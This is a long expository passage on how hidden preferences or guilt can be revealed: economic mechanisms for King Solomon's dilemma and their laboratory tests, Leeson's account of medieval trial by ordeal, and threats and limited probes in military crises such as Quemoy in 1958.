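Glazer and Ma assume that each woman knows what the child is worth to the other. Ponti adds that each must be rational and know that the other is. If the mother speaks first and thinks the impostor might buy the child at a loss, she may say "hers" to avoid the fine. The impostor then gets the child without having to carry out her threat to challenge.

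Learning from experience may not correct this mistake. Ponti modelled large populations of mothers and impostors who play repeatedly and gradually shift towards whichever strategy has done better. If enough impostors challenge in the early rounds, mothers learn to give up. Impostors then lose nothing by being ready to challenge, so they don't learn to stop. Ponti's remedy is to drop the fine and, when both women claim the child, hold a lottery to decide which of them must buy the child at the intermediate price. The mother then gains by claiming the child, whatever her rival does.

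Malice would make the impostor's threat credible. If the impostor valued depriving the mother at more than 30, she would rather buy the child at 70 than let the mother have him. If the mother spoke first and knew this, she would give him up. Solomon could raise the price to just under 100, but that would also fail if the impostor valued depriving the mother at more than 60.

The mechanism can also fail with three or more claimants. Glazer and Ma sketched a version for this case in which everyone but the first claimant begins by naming a fee for disputes. The lowest fee applies, and if it is zero, the first claimant wins outright. In *Distributing Awards Efficiently*, Bag and Sabourian (2004) point out that if two of the others both name zero, neither can change the result by naming a different fee. The prize can then go to the first claimant even if that claimant values it least, so Bag and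 Sabourian rewrote the rules to prevent this.

### What the later mechanisms relax

Solomon might not know the two valuations, so he couldn't be sure of setting a price between them. John Moore's 1992 mechanism lets the challenger name the price. The first woman then pays a fine and chooses whether to match that price. If she does, she buys the child at that price and the challenger pays a fine too.

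Elbittar and Di Giannatale (2010), in *King Solomon's Dilemma*, reason backwards through this game. If the impostor claims first, the mother can bid 60, which is more than the impostor would pay but less than the child is worth to the mother, so the impostor gains nothing by claiming. If the mother claims first, the impostor would have to bid over 100 to stop her from matching, and then pay that much for a child the impostor values at 40. The king no longer needs to know either woman's valuation, but the mother needs a good idea of the impostor's to choose a safe bid.

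The mechanism in *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (Mihara, 2011) requires the women to know less. Each knows her own valuation and which of them values the child more. Everyone, including the king, knows that the valuations differ by more than some minimum, say 50. The women simultaneously choose whether to enter an auction. If only one enters, she gets the child free. If both enter, each pays a fee of 50 and they hold a second-price auction.

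In the auction, each woman does best by bidding her true valuation. The mother would therefore win, pay the impostor's bid of 40 and the fee of 50, and still be 10 better off. Even if she doesn't know the impostor's valuation, she can be sure of some gain because the gap between their valuations is larger than the fee, so she enters. The impostor can work out that she would pay 50 and lose, so she stays out, and no auction takes place.

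Qin and Yang's 2009 auction does not require a known gap between the two women's valuations. As Mihara describes it, each woman's entry fee depends on the other's bid and on her own guess of that bid, so the auction works even when the valuations are very close. But each woman must estimate probabilities for what the child is worth to her rival, which Mihara's version does not require.

Mihara also warns that a mechanism can give the women a reason to conspire. In Olszewski's mechanism, a woman who says "mine" gets the child if the other says "hers". If both say "hers", they go to a second-price auction, in which each also pays a fee and receives the other's bid from the king. Suppose the fee is 10 and the mother bids 100, which is what the child is worth to her. Counting that value, each woman ends up with 90. The impostor could therefore pay the mother 11 to say "hers" instead of "mine".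 The mother would have 101 instead of the 100 she gets if both women are honest, and the impostor would have 79 instead of nothing. The king would be 80 poorer. In Mihara's own mechanism, the king only receives money from an auction, so the women have no surplus to share.

All these mechanisms measure the women's feelings in money, which suits a licence or a research grant better than a child. *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (Gans and Holden, 2022) offers a mechanism that uses only ordinal restrictions on preferences, which are assumptions about which outcomes a claimant prefers to which others, not how much she would pay for the difference. The mechanism has two rounds of claims and relies on the disputants knowing who the rightful owner is. Gans and Holden apply it to disputes over internet domain names and to impersonation on Twitter. They published *An Ordinal Solution to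 King Solomon's Dilemma* in 2025.

### How the mechanisms fare in the laboratory

In theory, these mechanisms always give the prize to the right claimant at no cost, but people in experiments have often failed to behave as the theory requires. *Solomon's Dilemma* (Ponti, Gantner and colleagues, 2003) tested Glazer and Ma's mechanism against Ponti's lottery version. According to Elbittar and Di Giannatale, the two mechanisms did equally well, and only a third of the allocations gave the prize to the right player free of charge, which is less than the half expected from a coin toss.

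Elbittar and Di Giannatale ran an experiment with students in Mexico City, who played ten rounds for money. They compared Moore's mechanism with Perry and Reny's auction, in which the winner may withdraw and hand over the prize. Neither mechanism gave the right player the prize at no cost significantly more than half the time.

Mihara's mechanism may require more steps of reasoning than most people can follow. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2001) tested a different mechanism and found that participants usually avoided plainly bad strategies but reasoned only a few steps further. Mihara's mechanism requires three such steps. The mother has to see that both women would bid truthfully, the mother then has to see that she should enter the auction, and the impostor has to see that the mother will enter.

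More recent results are better. *King Solomon's dilemma* (Hagiwara and Yonekura, 2023) tested Mihara's mechanism on 80 students in Tokyo, in four sessions of 20. Each student kept the role of high-value or low-value player for 20 rounds and faced changing opponents. The valuations were between 0 and 200 and differed by more than the entry fee of 50. Two sessions used sealed bids, and the other two used a clock auction, where the price rises until one bidder drops out. The best strategy is the same in both, but earlier experiments had shown that people find it more easily with a clock.

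| Auction used if both enter | Right player, no payment | Right player, with or without payment | Low-value players who entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | 72% and 76% | 87% and 89.5% | 24.3% |
| Rising clock | 78% and 95% | 96% and 98% | 12.8% |

Each pair of figures covers the two sessions of one kind. With the clock, the prize went to the right player significantly more often. The increase in free allocations to the right player was not significant at the usual 5% level. With so few sessions, one very successful group could account for much of that increase.

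Almost all the high-value players entered, as they should, so most failures came from low-value players who entered too. Low-value players entered more often when their own valuation was high. Hagiwara and Yonekura suspect that those who valued the prize at more than the fee thought they could win it. A few said in a questionnaire that they knew they should stay out but entered to make their opponents pay, much as Guha's impostor might. Entering out of spite cost them little, because the experimenters guaranteed everyone a minimum hourly payment. Keeping the roles fixed may also have encouraged envy.

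Practice helped in every session. In the first sealed-bid session, free allocations to the right player rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Solomon's original test would probably show the opposite trend, because impostors would learn to plead.

### Surprise threats and announced rules

Whether Solomon should have announced his rules depends on how likely the impostor was to see through a surprise. Suppose the mother always pleads, and the impostor sees through the test with probability q and pleads too. If both plead, Solomon has to toss a coin, so he judges correctly with probability 1 − q/2. The Tokyo sealed-bid sessions gave the prize to the right player about 88% of the time, which a surprise beats if q is below about 24%. The clock sessions reached 97%, which a surprise beats only if q is below 6%. Students playing for modest sums are a poor guide to how two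 mothers would behave before a king, but the comparison shows that even a small chance of the impostor seeing through the test can remove the advantage of surprise.

A surprise can nevertheless work where announced rules cannot. *Magical Implementation* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2024) studies tests that depend on concealment. In one example, two exam invigilators overhear a message whispered to a student. One dislikes the student and reports that the message was "α = 3". The other likes the student and reports that it was advice to solve the equation α + 1 = 4 first. The exam contains that equation, but neither invigilator has seen the exam.

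The second report is more credible because the hostile invigilator could have solved the equation and reported the answer, while the friendly one could hardly have guessed the equation from the answer. Glazer and Rubinstein show how a judge can create such an asymmetry deliberately, by giving each party a carefully worded description of the facts that would entitle that party to the prize. The judge doesn't need to assume that the honest party values the prize more. But the judge must not explain how he will decide between conflicting stories, because a cheat who understood the method could look for a lie that made the honest party seem to be the cheat.

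Concealment can also protect a test that is otherwise open. *Testing for Malice* (Guha, 2017) proposes an experiment in which two people take turns saying whether a prize is theirs. If both say "mine", the experimenter keeps it and charges each a tiny fee, which only a malicious person would pay to deprive the other. If only one claims it, the experimenter repeats the game with another copy of the prize and reverses the order of speaking. When neither player is malicious, whoever speaks first wins each round. If the same person wins both rounds, she is the malicious one. The experimenter does not mention the second round beforehand, so that the players respond to the first as if it were the only one.

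A judge who announces his rules gives up this protection. He also has to know enough about the claimants to set a suitable price or fee, and they have to be able to follow the reasoning. He must be willing to enforce payment when they make mistakes, even against the rightful claimant. In the Tokyo experiment, fees and winning bids took 17.9% of the total available to the players under sealed bidding and 5.1% under the clock.

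In return, he can use the same rules again with claimants who know exactly how they work. He can reach the right verdict without breaking his word or threatening anything he would be unwilling to do. Solomon's order did no harm because the impostor believed it. If she had realized he was bluffing and pleaded for the boy too, Solomon would only have failed to learn which woman was the mother. If both women had been too frightened of the king to object, he would have had to choose between killing the boy and showing that he had never meant the order.

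## Trial by ordeal

Unlike Solomon, medieval courts carried out the tests they threatened. Between the ninth and thirteenth centuries, European judges who could not settle a case by other means might order the accused to carry hot iron, reach into boiling water or enter a cold pool with their limbs bound. They regarded the outcome as *iudicium Dei*, the judgment of God, who would protect the innocent and expose the guilty.

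In the hot-iron ordeal, the accused carried a piece of glowing iron for nine feet. The iron weighed one pound, or three if the charge was grave or the defendant disreputable. A priest sealed the hand in a wrapping and opened it on the third day to see whether it was clean or foul. In the hot-water ordeal, the accused pulled a ring or stone from a boiling cauldron, and the priest inspected the arm in the same way. The cold-water ordeal gave an immediate result. Holy water would supposedly reject a guilty body, so the accused was judged innocent if he sank and guilty if he floated. BBC's *Trial by ordeal* tells of an Englishman called Ailward, who broke into a neighbour's house to collect a debt and denied being a thief. He floated, and the authorities blinded and mutilated him.

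Officially, then, the court's evidence was a direct effect. But hot iron burns the innocent as badly as the guilty, so without a miracle, a burn reveals no more about who stole a cow than the empty cinema seat reveals about Ben. The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Ordeals* (2012) that the courts still identified the guilty, by whether the accused was willing to undergo the test.

The law reserved ordeals for doubtful cases. If a defendant confessed or reliable witnesses testified against him, the court convicted him without one. If the evidence was weaker, he could often clear himself by swearing an oath, sometimes with a required number of supporters swearing alongside him. But courts refused the oaths of foreigners, perjurers, people with bad reputations and the unfree, who made up much of the population. A defendant who faced an ordeal could still confess, settle with his accuser or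 flee.

### Reading the choice instead of the wound

Leeson first considers the alternatives to an ordeal. If a judge had simply asked the accused whether he was guilty, everyone would have said no. A threat of torture terrible enough to make the guilty confess would have made the innocent confess too. In both cases the guilty and the innocent would have given the same answer, so the judge could not have used it to tell them apart.

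In Leeson's example, a farmer accuses his neighbour Frithogar of stealing an animal, and the court orders an ordeal. Suppose Frithogar loses 10 if he fails (counting both the burn and the sentence), 4 if he confesses or settles, and nothing if he passes. Suppose also that he believes God decides the result. If he is guilty, he expects to fail and lose 10, so he declines the ordeal and loses 4. If he is innocent, he expects to pass, so he accepts. The priest can therefore infer from Frithogar's choice whether he is guilty, before anyone heats the iron.

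The priest must then make sure that the innocent Frithogar comes to no harm. Leeson finds several opportunities for this in a set of tenth-century English instructions. Once the fire was in the church, only the priest and the accused could enter at first, so the priest could control the heat or prepare a cooler iron to substitute later. The iron had to lie on the dying coals until his last prayer, which he could prolong to let it cool. He sprinkled the accused's hand with holy water just before the test, while the witnesses stood back along the walls. Three days later, he decided what counted as a clean hand. If he used these opportunities, the wound gave him no evidence about guilt, but it showed the public what he had already inferred from the accused's choice.

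On this account, the ordeal also preserves the belief it depends on, because the guilty decline it and never discover that they might have passed, while the innocent take it and pass as they expected. The priest may share that belief and think that God is guiding his hand.

### How much belief the test needs

It is harder to tell guilty sceptics from innocent ones. Suppose that Frithogar thinks there is only a 30% chance that God decides, and a 70% chance that the priest will clear him, as he clears everyone. If he is guilty, he expects to lose 3 by accepting and 4 by declining, so he accepts, just as he would if he were innocent. With these losses, an ordeal that everyone passes stops separating the guilty from the innocent once the accused think the chance that God decides is below 40%. The ordeal would therefore stop working if the accused knew what the priest was doing, whereas the mechanisms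 that economists designed for Solomon work when the claimants know the rules.

Leeson's solution is for the priest to condemn some of those who accept the ordeal. Guilty sceptics then risk condemnation even if God is absent. But innocent sceptics face the same risk, so the priest must not condemn too many.

| Belief that God decides | Share the priest must condemn to deter the guilty | Share at which the innocent also decline |
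|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 14% | 57% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 33% | 44% |
| 0% | No share separates them | 40% |

Any belief in ordeals above zero allows some separation of the guilty from the innocent, but as belief weakens, the priest has to condemn more innocent people. These mistakes can in turn weaken belief. In one case, the authorities hanged a man who had failed an ordeal on a murder charge, and a few weeks later his supposed victim came home. Leeson thinks such discoveries were rare because courts used ordeals only where other evidence was unlikely to turn up.

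Wiese, in a paper also titled *Ordeals*, objects to Leeson's treating the observed failure rate as the chance that a priest, left to himself, would condemn the accused. An accused who partly believes in the ordeal may attribute some past failures to God exposing the guilty. His estimate of the priest's chance of condemning him then equals the failure rate only if he thinks the share of guilty people among those who underwent ordeals equals the share who failed. Although the priest controls how many people pass, he doesn't control what the accused concludes from it.

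The table also assumes that all the accused believe equally strongly and that the priest knows how strongly. Suppose instead that some believe completely and the others not at all, that the priest can't tell them apart, and that half of each group are guilty. If he clears everyone who accepts the ordeal, the guilty sceptics will accept along with all the innocent. When a quarter of the accused are sceptics, one in five of those who accept is guilty, and the choice carries 0.55 bits instead of 1. If the priest wants to be at least 80% sure of innocence before he clears anyone, sceptics can make up at most a quarter of the accused. He could deter the sceptics from accepting by condemning more than 40% of those who accept, but then everyone he condemned this way would be an innocent believer.

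Two historical patterns support the idea that ordeals needed belief. First, Christian courts generally exempted Jews, for whom the priest's blessing meant nothing, and accepted witnesses and oaths from them instead. Second, ordeals declined after the Fourth Lateran Council forbade priests to bless them in 1215. Denmark abolished them in 1216, England in 1219 and Scotland in 1230, though they lasted longer in countries where priests ignored the ban, such as Hungary. The council also condemned judicial combat, in which the parties or their champions fought, but combat didn't depend on a priest's blessing and continued in England until the fifteenth century. Neither pattern shows that ordeals distinguished the guilty from the innocent. Courts might have exempted Jews simply because they thought a Christian rite unsuitable for them, and a ceremony that requires a priest is hard to continue without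 one, even if it doesn't identify the guilty.

### The register from Várad

The best record of outcomes comes from Várad, Hungary (now Oradea, Romania), where clergy held hot-iron ordeals in the cathedral between 1208 and 1235. Leeson counts 308 cases, of which 100 had no final result because the parties settled (75 cases) or the accuser withdrew (25). Of the 208 that reached a result, 130 (62.5%) ended in exoneration and 78 in failure.

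Makó Lupescu (1999), in *The Trial by Hot Iron Ceremony*, counts differently and finds 345 hot-iron cases involving 353 people as bearers of the iron. According to the register, 222 of them were innocent and 101 guilty, while the other 30 had no ordinary verdict. The exoneration rate among those with a verdict was therefore 69%, close to Leeson's figure. But the register has entries for only 14 of the years it spans, and even those years are incomplete.

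Red-hot iron should injure almost anyone who carries it nine feet, so these figures are good evidence that the iron was often cooler than it should have been, or that priests overlooked many burns. They don't establish that the people who passed were innocent, because no independent record of their guilt survives. Leeson's theory implies that the defendants who settled were guilty, but he acknowledges that there is no way to check this.

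The 78 failures are harder for the theory to explain. If everyone believed completely, nobody would fail. Leeson argues that the priests had to condemn a few people to deter sceptics, and that belief was strong enough to keep the number modest. But if the penalty were 4 for declining and 10 for failing, a priest who condemned no more people than necessary would condemn 37.5% only if belief had fallen to about 4%. For that failure rate to fit a belief of 90%, the penalty for declining would have to be about 94% of the penalty for failing. This is conceivable where a confessed thief faced nearly the same sentence as one who failed, but a guilty person then had little to lose by trying the iron.

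Those who failed the ordeal might instead have been guilty people who took a chance. Leeson allows for this, and notes that priests spent several days with the accused beforehand and may have picked up other clues. If the priests were always right and everyone who settled was also guilty, the defendant still went through with the ordeal in 78 of the 153 cases with a guilty defendant, just over half. So even on assumptions that favour the courts, the defendant's choice alone did not reliably separate the guilty from the innocent.

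The accused did not always carry the iron themselves. Makó Lupescu found 32 cases in which someone carried it for the accused and 21 in which one or more people carried it for a community. A man named Scegen carried it for his daughter and burned his hand. Leeson argues that substitutes don't affect the sorting, because the guilty party still expects the substitute to fail the test. But a substitute who decides without knowing the facts reveals only how far he trusts the accused.

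Sometimes one party's readiness to undergo the test changed the other's mind. In a dispute of 1220, Zauida gave up his case when his opponent Saden was ready to carry the iron, and said he had mistaken the other man's ox for his own. Makó Lupescu counts 26 cases that ended in such a confession, 61 that ended in an agreement and 29 in which a party failed to appear. Some old Indian law texts required the accuser to consent to an ordeal and set a punishment for him if the accused passed. Wiese extends Leeson's model to such cases. If both parties thought an innocent defendant had a 95% chance of passing, a dishonest accuser would go ahead only if his claim was worth more than 19 times the punishment. An accuser's response could therefore reveal whether his accusation was honest, just as a defendant's could reveal guilt.

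### Other explanations for the acquittals

Early historians tended to dismiss ordeals as barbaric and irrational. Later historians, as *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof* (2015) recounts, asked what purposes ordeals served. Most of the purposes they proposed don't depend on ordeals having found the truth.

One answer is that people used the ordeal to break a deadlock. The medievalist Jonathan Jarrett, in History News Network's *Just one long ordeal?* (2010), argues that medieval justice often aimed at peace rather than a correct verdict, and that people turned to the ordeal when one side refused to compromise. He cites Stephen White's study of disputes in western France between 1050 and 1110, in which most proposed ordeals never took place, and it was often the proposer who backed out. If this is right, we should expect many cancellations but no particular acquittal rate.

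Leeson's theory also predicts cancellations, but for a different reason. White points out that an experienced litigant knew someone could rig an ordeal and that friendly judges were better than hostile ones. An innocent person with powerful enemies might therefore decline the ordeal, while a guilty one with friends on the bench might accept it. The choice would then reveal more about the accused person's political prospects than about their guilt.

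Jarrett also describes a guilty man who volunteered for an ordeal. In 988, a Catalan monastery accused Sentemir of having his wife burn a will that left the monastery a bequest. He offered to undergo the ordeal of boiling water, trusting in incantations, but he burned his hand and confessed. The monastery's abbot was one of the judges and stood to gain from the verdict, so the priests had a reason to keep the water hot. Even so, Sentemir's willingness wrongly suggested that he was innocent.

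Sincere believers could also have reasons to accept the ordeal when guilty. Larson retells a story from Caesarius of Heisterbach's *Dialogue on Miracles* about a fisherman who had repeatedly slept with a woman outside marriage. He confessed privately to a priest, who assured him that he could carry the iron without fear as long as he never sinned again. He carried it and was acquitted. This is a religious tale rather than a court record, but a guilty person who believed it could undergo the ordeal as confidently as an innocent one. Leeson's test therefore requires people to believe both that God decides the outcome and that he won't spare a guilty person who has repented.

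Other historians, including Rebecca Colman, Peter Brown and Paul Hyams, see ordeals as a way for a community to reach agreement. Neighbours and priests could interpret a half-healed hand or a body that only just sank either way, so they could settle on a verdict they could accept. If so, well-liked defendants should have passed more often, whether guilty or not. English law of the later twelfth century did give some weight to reputation, since a defendant who passed but was notorious among his neighbours still had to leave the kingdom.

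A third possibility is that many people could pass the test without help. Kerr, Forsyth and Plyley (1992), in *Cold Water and Hot Iron*, found 19 outcomes in English court rolls. All three people who carried iron passed, as did 14 of the 16 who went into the water. Leeson reports their estimate that a lean man has about an 80% chance of sinking, and so passing, compared with 40% for a lean woman. Even if no priest interfered, about 13 of 16 lean men would pass on average, and 14 or more would pass about a third of the time.

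The courts seem to have taken advantage of this. In English records from 1194 to 1208, judges sent 79 of 84 men to cold water and all seven women to hot iron. Leeson infers that the judges took accepting an ordeal as a sign of innocence, and so wanted people who accepted to pass. Kerr and colleagues regard the ordeal as a form of mercy, which would also explain why judges chose tests that people could pass. On their account, however, the guilty should pass about as often as the innocent, and the surviving records can't show whether they did.

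Some scholars have suggested that fear made the guilty more likely to fail. J. D. M. Derrett proposed for Indian ordeals that a calm person sweats less and so blisters less, and can stay under water longer. Wiese finds this unconvincing. If it were true, the wound would be evidence, and an ordeal could identify the guilty even if nobody could decline it. On Leeson's account, if the ordeal were compulsory, the priest could not infer guilt or innocence from the defendant's choice, so he would have to decide whom to spare by other means.

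## Threats and probes in military crises

No court can test two states in a dispute as a medieval court could test the accused, so each government has to find out for itself what the other would fight for. Because each has reason to seem more determined than it is, asking may not help, as Soviet negotiators discovered with the Finns in 1939. A government can instead take a small action and watch how the other side reacts.

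*Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (George and Smoke, 1974) examined how American deterrence broke down in the early Cold War. Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the costs and risks of an action outweigh the benefits. George and Smoke identified three ways it fails, which Levy (2008) sets out in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*. Each depends on what the challenger believes about the defender's commitment. If the challenger thinks the commitment is weak, it may simply take what it wants. If it is sure the commitment is firm, it may apply controlled pressure and hope to wear it down. If it can't tell, it may try a limited probe, a small, reversible challenge that creates a controlled crisis and forces the defender to clarify its position.

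A useful probe is more serious than a patrol boat straying over a line for an hour, which may draw no reaction, and less serious than an invasion of the capital, which almost any state would resist. The challenger must also be able to call the probe off. In nearly all of George and Smoke's cases, the challenger first satisfied itself that it could calculate and control the risks.

A defender's own threats can help a challenger choose its probe, because a precise threat also shows what the defender has not threatened. By 1958 the United States had made it clear that it would answer a military attack on West Berlin, an enclave deep inside East Germany. Instead of attacking or blockading the city, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened to give East Germany control of the access routes unless the Western powers agreed within six months to make West Berlin a "free city". His note was vague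 enough that two days later he could suggest the deadline applied only to the start of negotiations, and he gradually backed away from it. George and Smoke describe this as "designing around" deterrence. The approach exposed him to little risk, and at one point the Western allies offered him significant concessions.

### The shelling of Quemoy in 1958

In 1958 Nationalist troops still garrisoned Quemoy, a small group of islands just off the Chinese coast. Their government had lost the Chinese civil war and withdrawn to Taiwan. A 1954 treaty committed the United States to defend Taiwan and the nearby Penghu islands but left the defense of Quemoy to the president's discretion. American policy was to help defend Quemoy only if Taiwan's safety required it. The Communist government in Beijing couldn't tell from the treaty what the president would decide.

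American analysts in the 1960s concluded that Beijing attacked to find out how the other side would respond. On 23 August its artillery fired some 40,000 shells at the islands. For the next two weeks, guns and torpedo boats kept supply ships from landing, and radio broadcasts urged the garrison to surrender. But Beijing did not try to invade, and its newspapers played the affair down, so it could have stopped the bombardment at short notice without losing much face.

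The United States responded in steps. On 25 August a White House meeting approved reinforcements and preparations to escort Nationalist supply ships. Four days later, a second meeting authorised escorts to within three miles of Quemoy. In early September the government declared that Taiwan's security had become increasingly related to Quemoy's defence, and John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, went further in a briefing to reporters. The first escorted convoy sailed on 7 September. Senior officials privately agreed that they would ultimately need nuclear weapons to hold the islands but should begin with conventional forces.

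Beijing almost entirely stopped firing after 2 September, and on 6 September Premier Zhou Enlai offered to reopen talks with the United States. He seems to have concluded that the Americans would probably fight if China invaded. But the lull began before the first convoy sailed, so the convoy can't have caused it. Beijing may have been reacting to the naval build-up of late August, or may have planned the pause all along. It then kept up the blockade until it declared a ceasefire on 6 October, perhaps to see whether the convoys could get enough supplies through.

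Beijing may also have created part of the commitment it was trying to measure. Officials just below the president had decided on 22 August, the day before the attack, that the United States would help defend the islands. But they found it hard to judge how much political damage would follow from losing territory with so little military value, and once the shelling began, they exaggerated the damage to be safe. The response was therefore good evidence of American resolve after the shelling began, but weaker evidence of resolve before it.

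American officials wanted Beijing to know that they would act, but they feared that the Nationalists would exploit the same knowledge. So at first they ordered the American commander on Taiwan not to reveal their plans. Their fear was reasonable, because once the Nationalists became confident of an American escort, they cut back their own efforts to supply the islands and pressed for permission to bomb the mainland. Some American officials suspected them of trying to start a larger war.

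Historians disagree about whether Beijing meant the shelling as a probe. The analysts who first described it as one had American files and interviews but few Chinese sources. A commentary from the Hoover Institution emphasises the shelling's propaganda value to Mao Zedong and argues that he thought the risk was low because the treaty did not cover the islands. If he was confident of that, he had less to learn from a probe. Historians such as Chen Jian and Thomas Christensen point to domestic politics, arguing that Mao wanted a foreign crisis to rally the population behind the Great Leap Forward, his drive for rapid industrialisation. On another view, Beijing wanted to force the Nationalists off the islands and would have done so if the American commitment had proved weak.

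The Chinese press played down the shelling for two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a purely domestic motive, because a leader who wanted to rally the public had little reason to minimize it. The public campaign began only around 6 September, when the *People's Daily* gave most of its front page to Zhou's offer and crowds met to call for the liberation of Taiwan. This sequence fits a probe that Mao later used for domestic purposes, though he may have intended both from the start.

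In *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, Kilgour and Zagare (2007) model what a challenger should do when a defender unexpectedly resists. In their numerical example, the challenger gets 60 if it leaves things as they are, 100 if it makes a demand and the defender gives in, and 40 if the defender resists at the same level and the conflict does not escalate. If these are the only possible outcomes, the challenger should make the demand whenever it thinks the chance of resistance is below two thirds. A rational challenger may therefore probe even if it thinks resistance is more likely than not.

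Once the defender has resisted, the challenger can escalate. It gets 45 if the defender then yields, but at most 25 if the defender escalates too, so it should stop if it puts the chance of a matching escalation above one in four. The resistance itself is evidence about that chance, but only if defenders who resist a small challenge are usually also willing to fight a larger war. Kilgour and Zagare give the example of France, which gave up its plan to control the upper Nile in 1898 when Britain unexpectedly resisted at Fashoda. But in 1958, an American destroyer beside a supply ship was good evidence that the president would protect convoys and much weaker evidence that he would use nuclear weapons to hold Quemoy.

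### Why words may reveal little

A threat also gives its target information about the threatener, if the target has reason to believe it. In 1950, during the Korean War, China warned that it would intervene if the American-led United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. China would have had just as much reason to issue this warning even if it had not intended to fight. The UN forces advanced anyway, because their commanders thought intervention unlikely. When Chinese troops attacked, the American government decided within days to try to limit the war. Kilgour and Zagare argue that both decisions could have been rational, given what American leaders believed beforehand.

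Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) states that a threat reveals resolve only if it carries a greater expected loss for a government that is reluctant to fight than for one that is willing. Two governments that expect the same loss and the same benefit from a threat will make the same choice, so a large loss alone does not show which one is willing to fight.

Suppose a government gains 10 if its target gives way, and that 40% of targets would give way to a threat they believed, while the rest would resist. A determined government would fight those who resist, but an opportunist would back down. If an opportunist loses only 1 by backing down, it gains 3.4 on average from a threat that targets believe (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1). Opportunists would therefore threaten as readily as determined governments, and targets would have little reason to believe either. If an opportunist loses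 7 by backing down, the same threat leaves it 0.2 worse off on average, so only determined governments make threats.

Fearon argues that this cost usually comes from the leader's domestic audience, which may be the voters or a small ruling committee. A leader who makes a public threat and then retreats often attracts more criticism than one who gives way quietly at the start. But foreign governments can find it hard to judge how large these "audience costs" are. When Saddam Hussein declared in 1990 that he would fight to keep Kuwait, outsiders could not easily tell whether he would suffer at home for bluffing. The leader of a small country may even be praised at home for standing up to a bully and then backing down.

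A government can also make a threat credible through commitment, which Fearon distinguishes from costly signals because it visibly changes what the government will prefer when the time comes, rather than revealing what it already prefers. The Western garrisons in West Berlin were far too small to defend the city, but George and Smoke explain that they were just large enough that the Soviets would have needed substantial military force to take it quickly. Western governments would then have found it very hard not to respond. Such a "trip-wire" makes it harder for an opponent to try a small, ambiguous attack, though it did not stop Khrushchev from probing with a diplomatic note.

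In practice, leaders seldom commit themselves irrevocably to carrying out a threat. Kilgour and Zagare cite several studies that found commitment tactics rare in real crises, and point to the extreme caution of American and Soviet leaders in the worst moments of the Cold War. A leader who fears an accidental war has good reason to leave himself a way to back down, even if this makes his threats less convincing.

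### Threats that cost nothing to make

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria-Hungary would be against German interests. Although the reply was private and no troops moved, the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, thought it had created a "new situation", and from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

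*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses this case to argue that a private threat can be informative even without audience costs. An applicant for a pilot's job has a reason not to exaggerate her flying experience, even if the lie itself carries no penalty, because she may be believed and have to fly the aircraft. Similarly, a government that makes a threat may suffer because the target believes it. Germany and Russia both knew that an offended Russia might ally with France, Germany's principal enemy since their war six years earlier. A German government that cared little about Austria-Hungary would not have taken that risk, so Germany's reply was evidence that it cared a good deal.

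Most earlier models allowed the target only to give in or stand firm. In Trager's model it can also prepare for war, by arming or finding allies, and then attack. A threat therefore makes the target more likely to give in, but it also makes a determined target more likely to prepare and fight. A threatener that is reluctant to fight has more to fear from that response, so it may prefer to say nothing.

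In Trager's numerical example, the target initially thinks there is a 14% chance that the threatener would fight over the issue. The threatener makes a threat 46% of the time. Every government that would fight makes a threat, but so do a larger number that are only willing to risk a war, so a threat raises the target's estimate to just 31%. Without a threat, the estimate falls to zero. On average, the target learns a little under 0.2 bits about whether the threatener would fight. Although more than two thirds of threats come from governments that would not carry them out, 66% of targets give in to a threat and none give in without one. The other 34% prepare for war and attack, and the danger of this response is what makes threats believable.

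Threats reveal a government's determination only when the risk that they will lead the target to prepare is neither too low nor too high. If targets are very likely to give in, even a reluctant government has little to lose by threatening, so all governments do it and targets learn nothing. If targets are very likely to prepare, a determined government may stay quiet to catch its opponent off guard. Trager suggests that this is why Israel gave no warning before it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, since Iraq would probably have strengthened its air defences rather than stopped construction. Some wars may therefore begin because a government chose to hide its determination from an opponent that would have given in if it had known.

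Words need not be informative in Trager's model. It always has another equilibrium in which the target ignores whatever the threatener says, so the threatener has no reason to say anything meaningful. Reputation is another possible explanation for the 1876 case, since governments often want to be known for keeping their word, and this could make private threats believable. But Trager thinks Bismarck's reply was too noncommittal to put much of Germany's reputation at stake, and that Bismarck worried more about driving Russia towards France.

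### When the move itself matters

A verbal threat affects a crisis by changing what the other side believes or does. A government that calls up its reservists or sends a fleet also changes its position in any war that follows. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, writes that such moves are costly in themselves, shift the balance of power, and can reveal what a state's forces are capable of. Their direct effect can therefore matter more than anything either side learns.

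Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each, and each would lose 45 by fighting. The state that holds it has a 60% chance of winning a war. Fighting is worth 15 to the holder (60 − 45) and −5 to the claimant (40 − 45), so a verbal threat from the claimant is an obvious bluff. The claimant then spends 10 on mobilising, which raises its chance of winning to 60%. Fighting is now worth 15 to the claimant, leaving aside the 10 it has already spent, and −5 to the holder, so the holder would do better to give up the province.

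Both states in this example know all the figures throughout, so neither learns anything about the other's preferences from the mobilisation or the retreat. The threat works because the claimant has made itself willing to fight and made fighting less attractive to the holder. Anna's empty cinema seat, by contrast, changed nothing about who would give way next time.

Slantchev concludes that military threats can win concessions with less risk of war than other forms of coercion, but that they have to be expensive. A token deployment would not change the likely result of a battle or convince an opponent that it could. A powerful state may have to mobilise far more force than the issue seems to justify. The expense can also make war more likely, because a leader who finds it too expensive to frighten an opponent into yielding may decide to fight instead.

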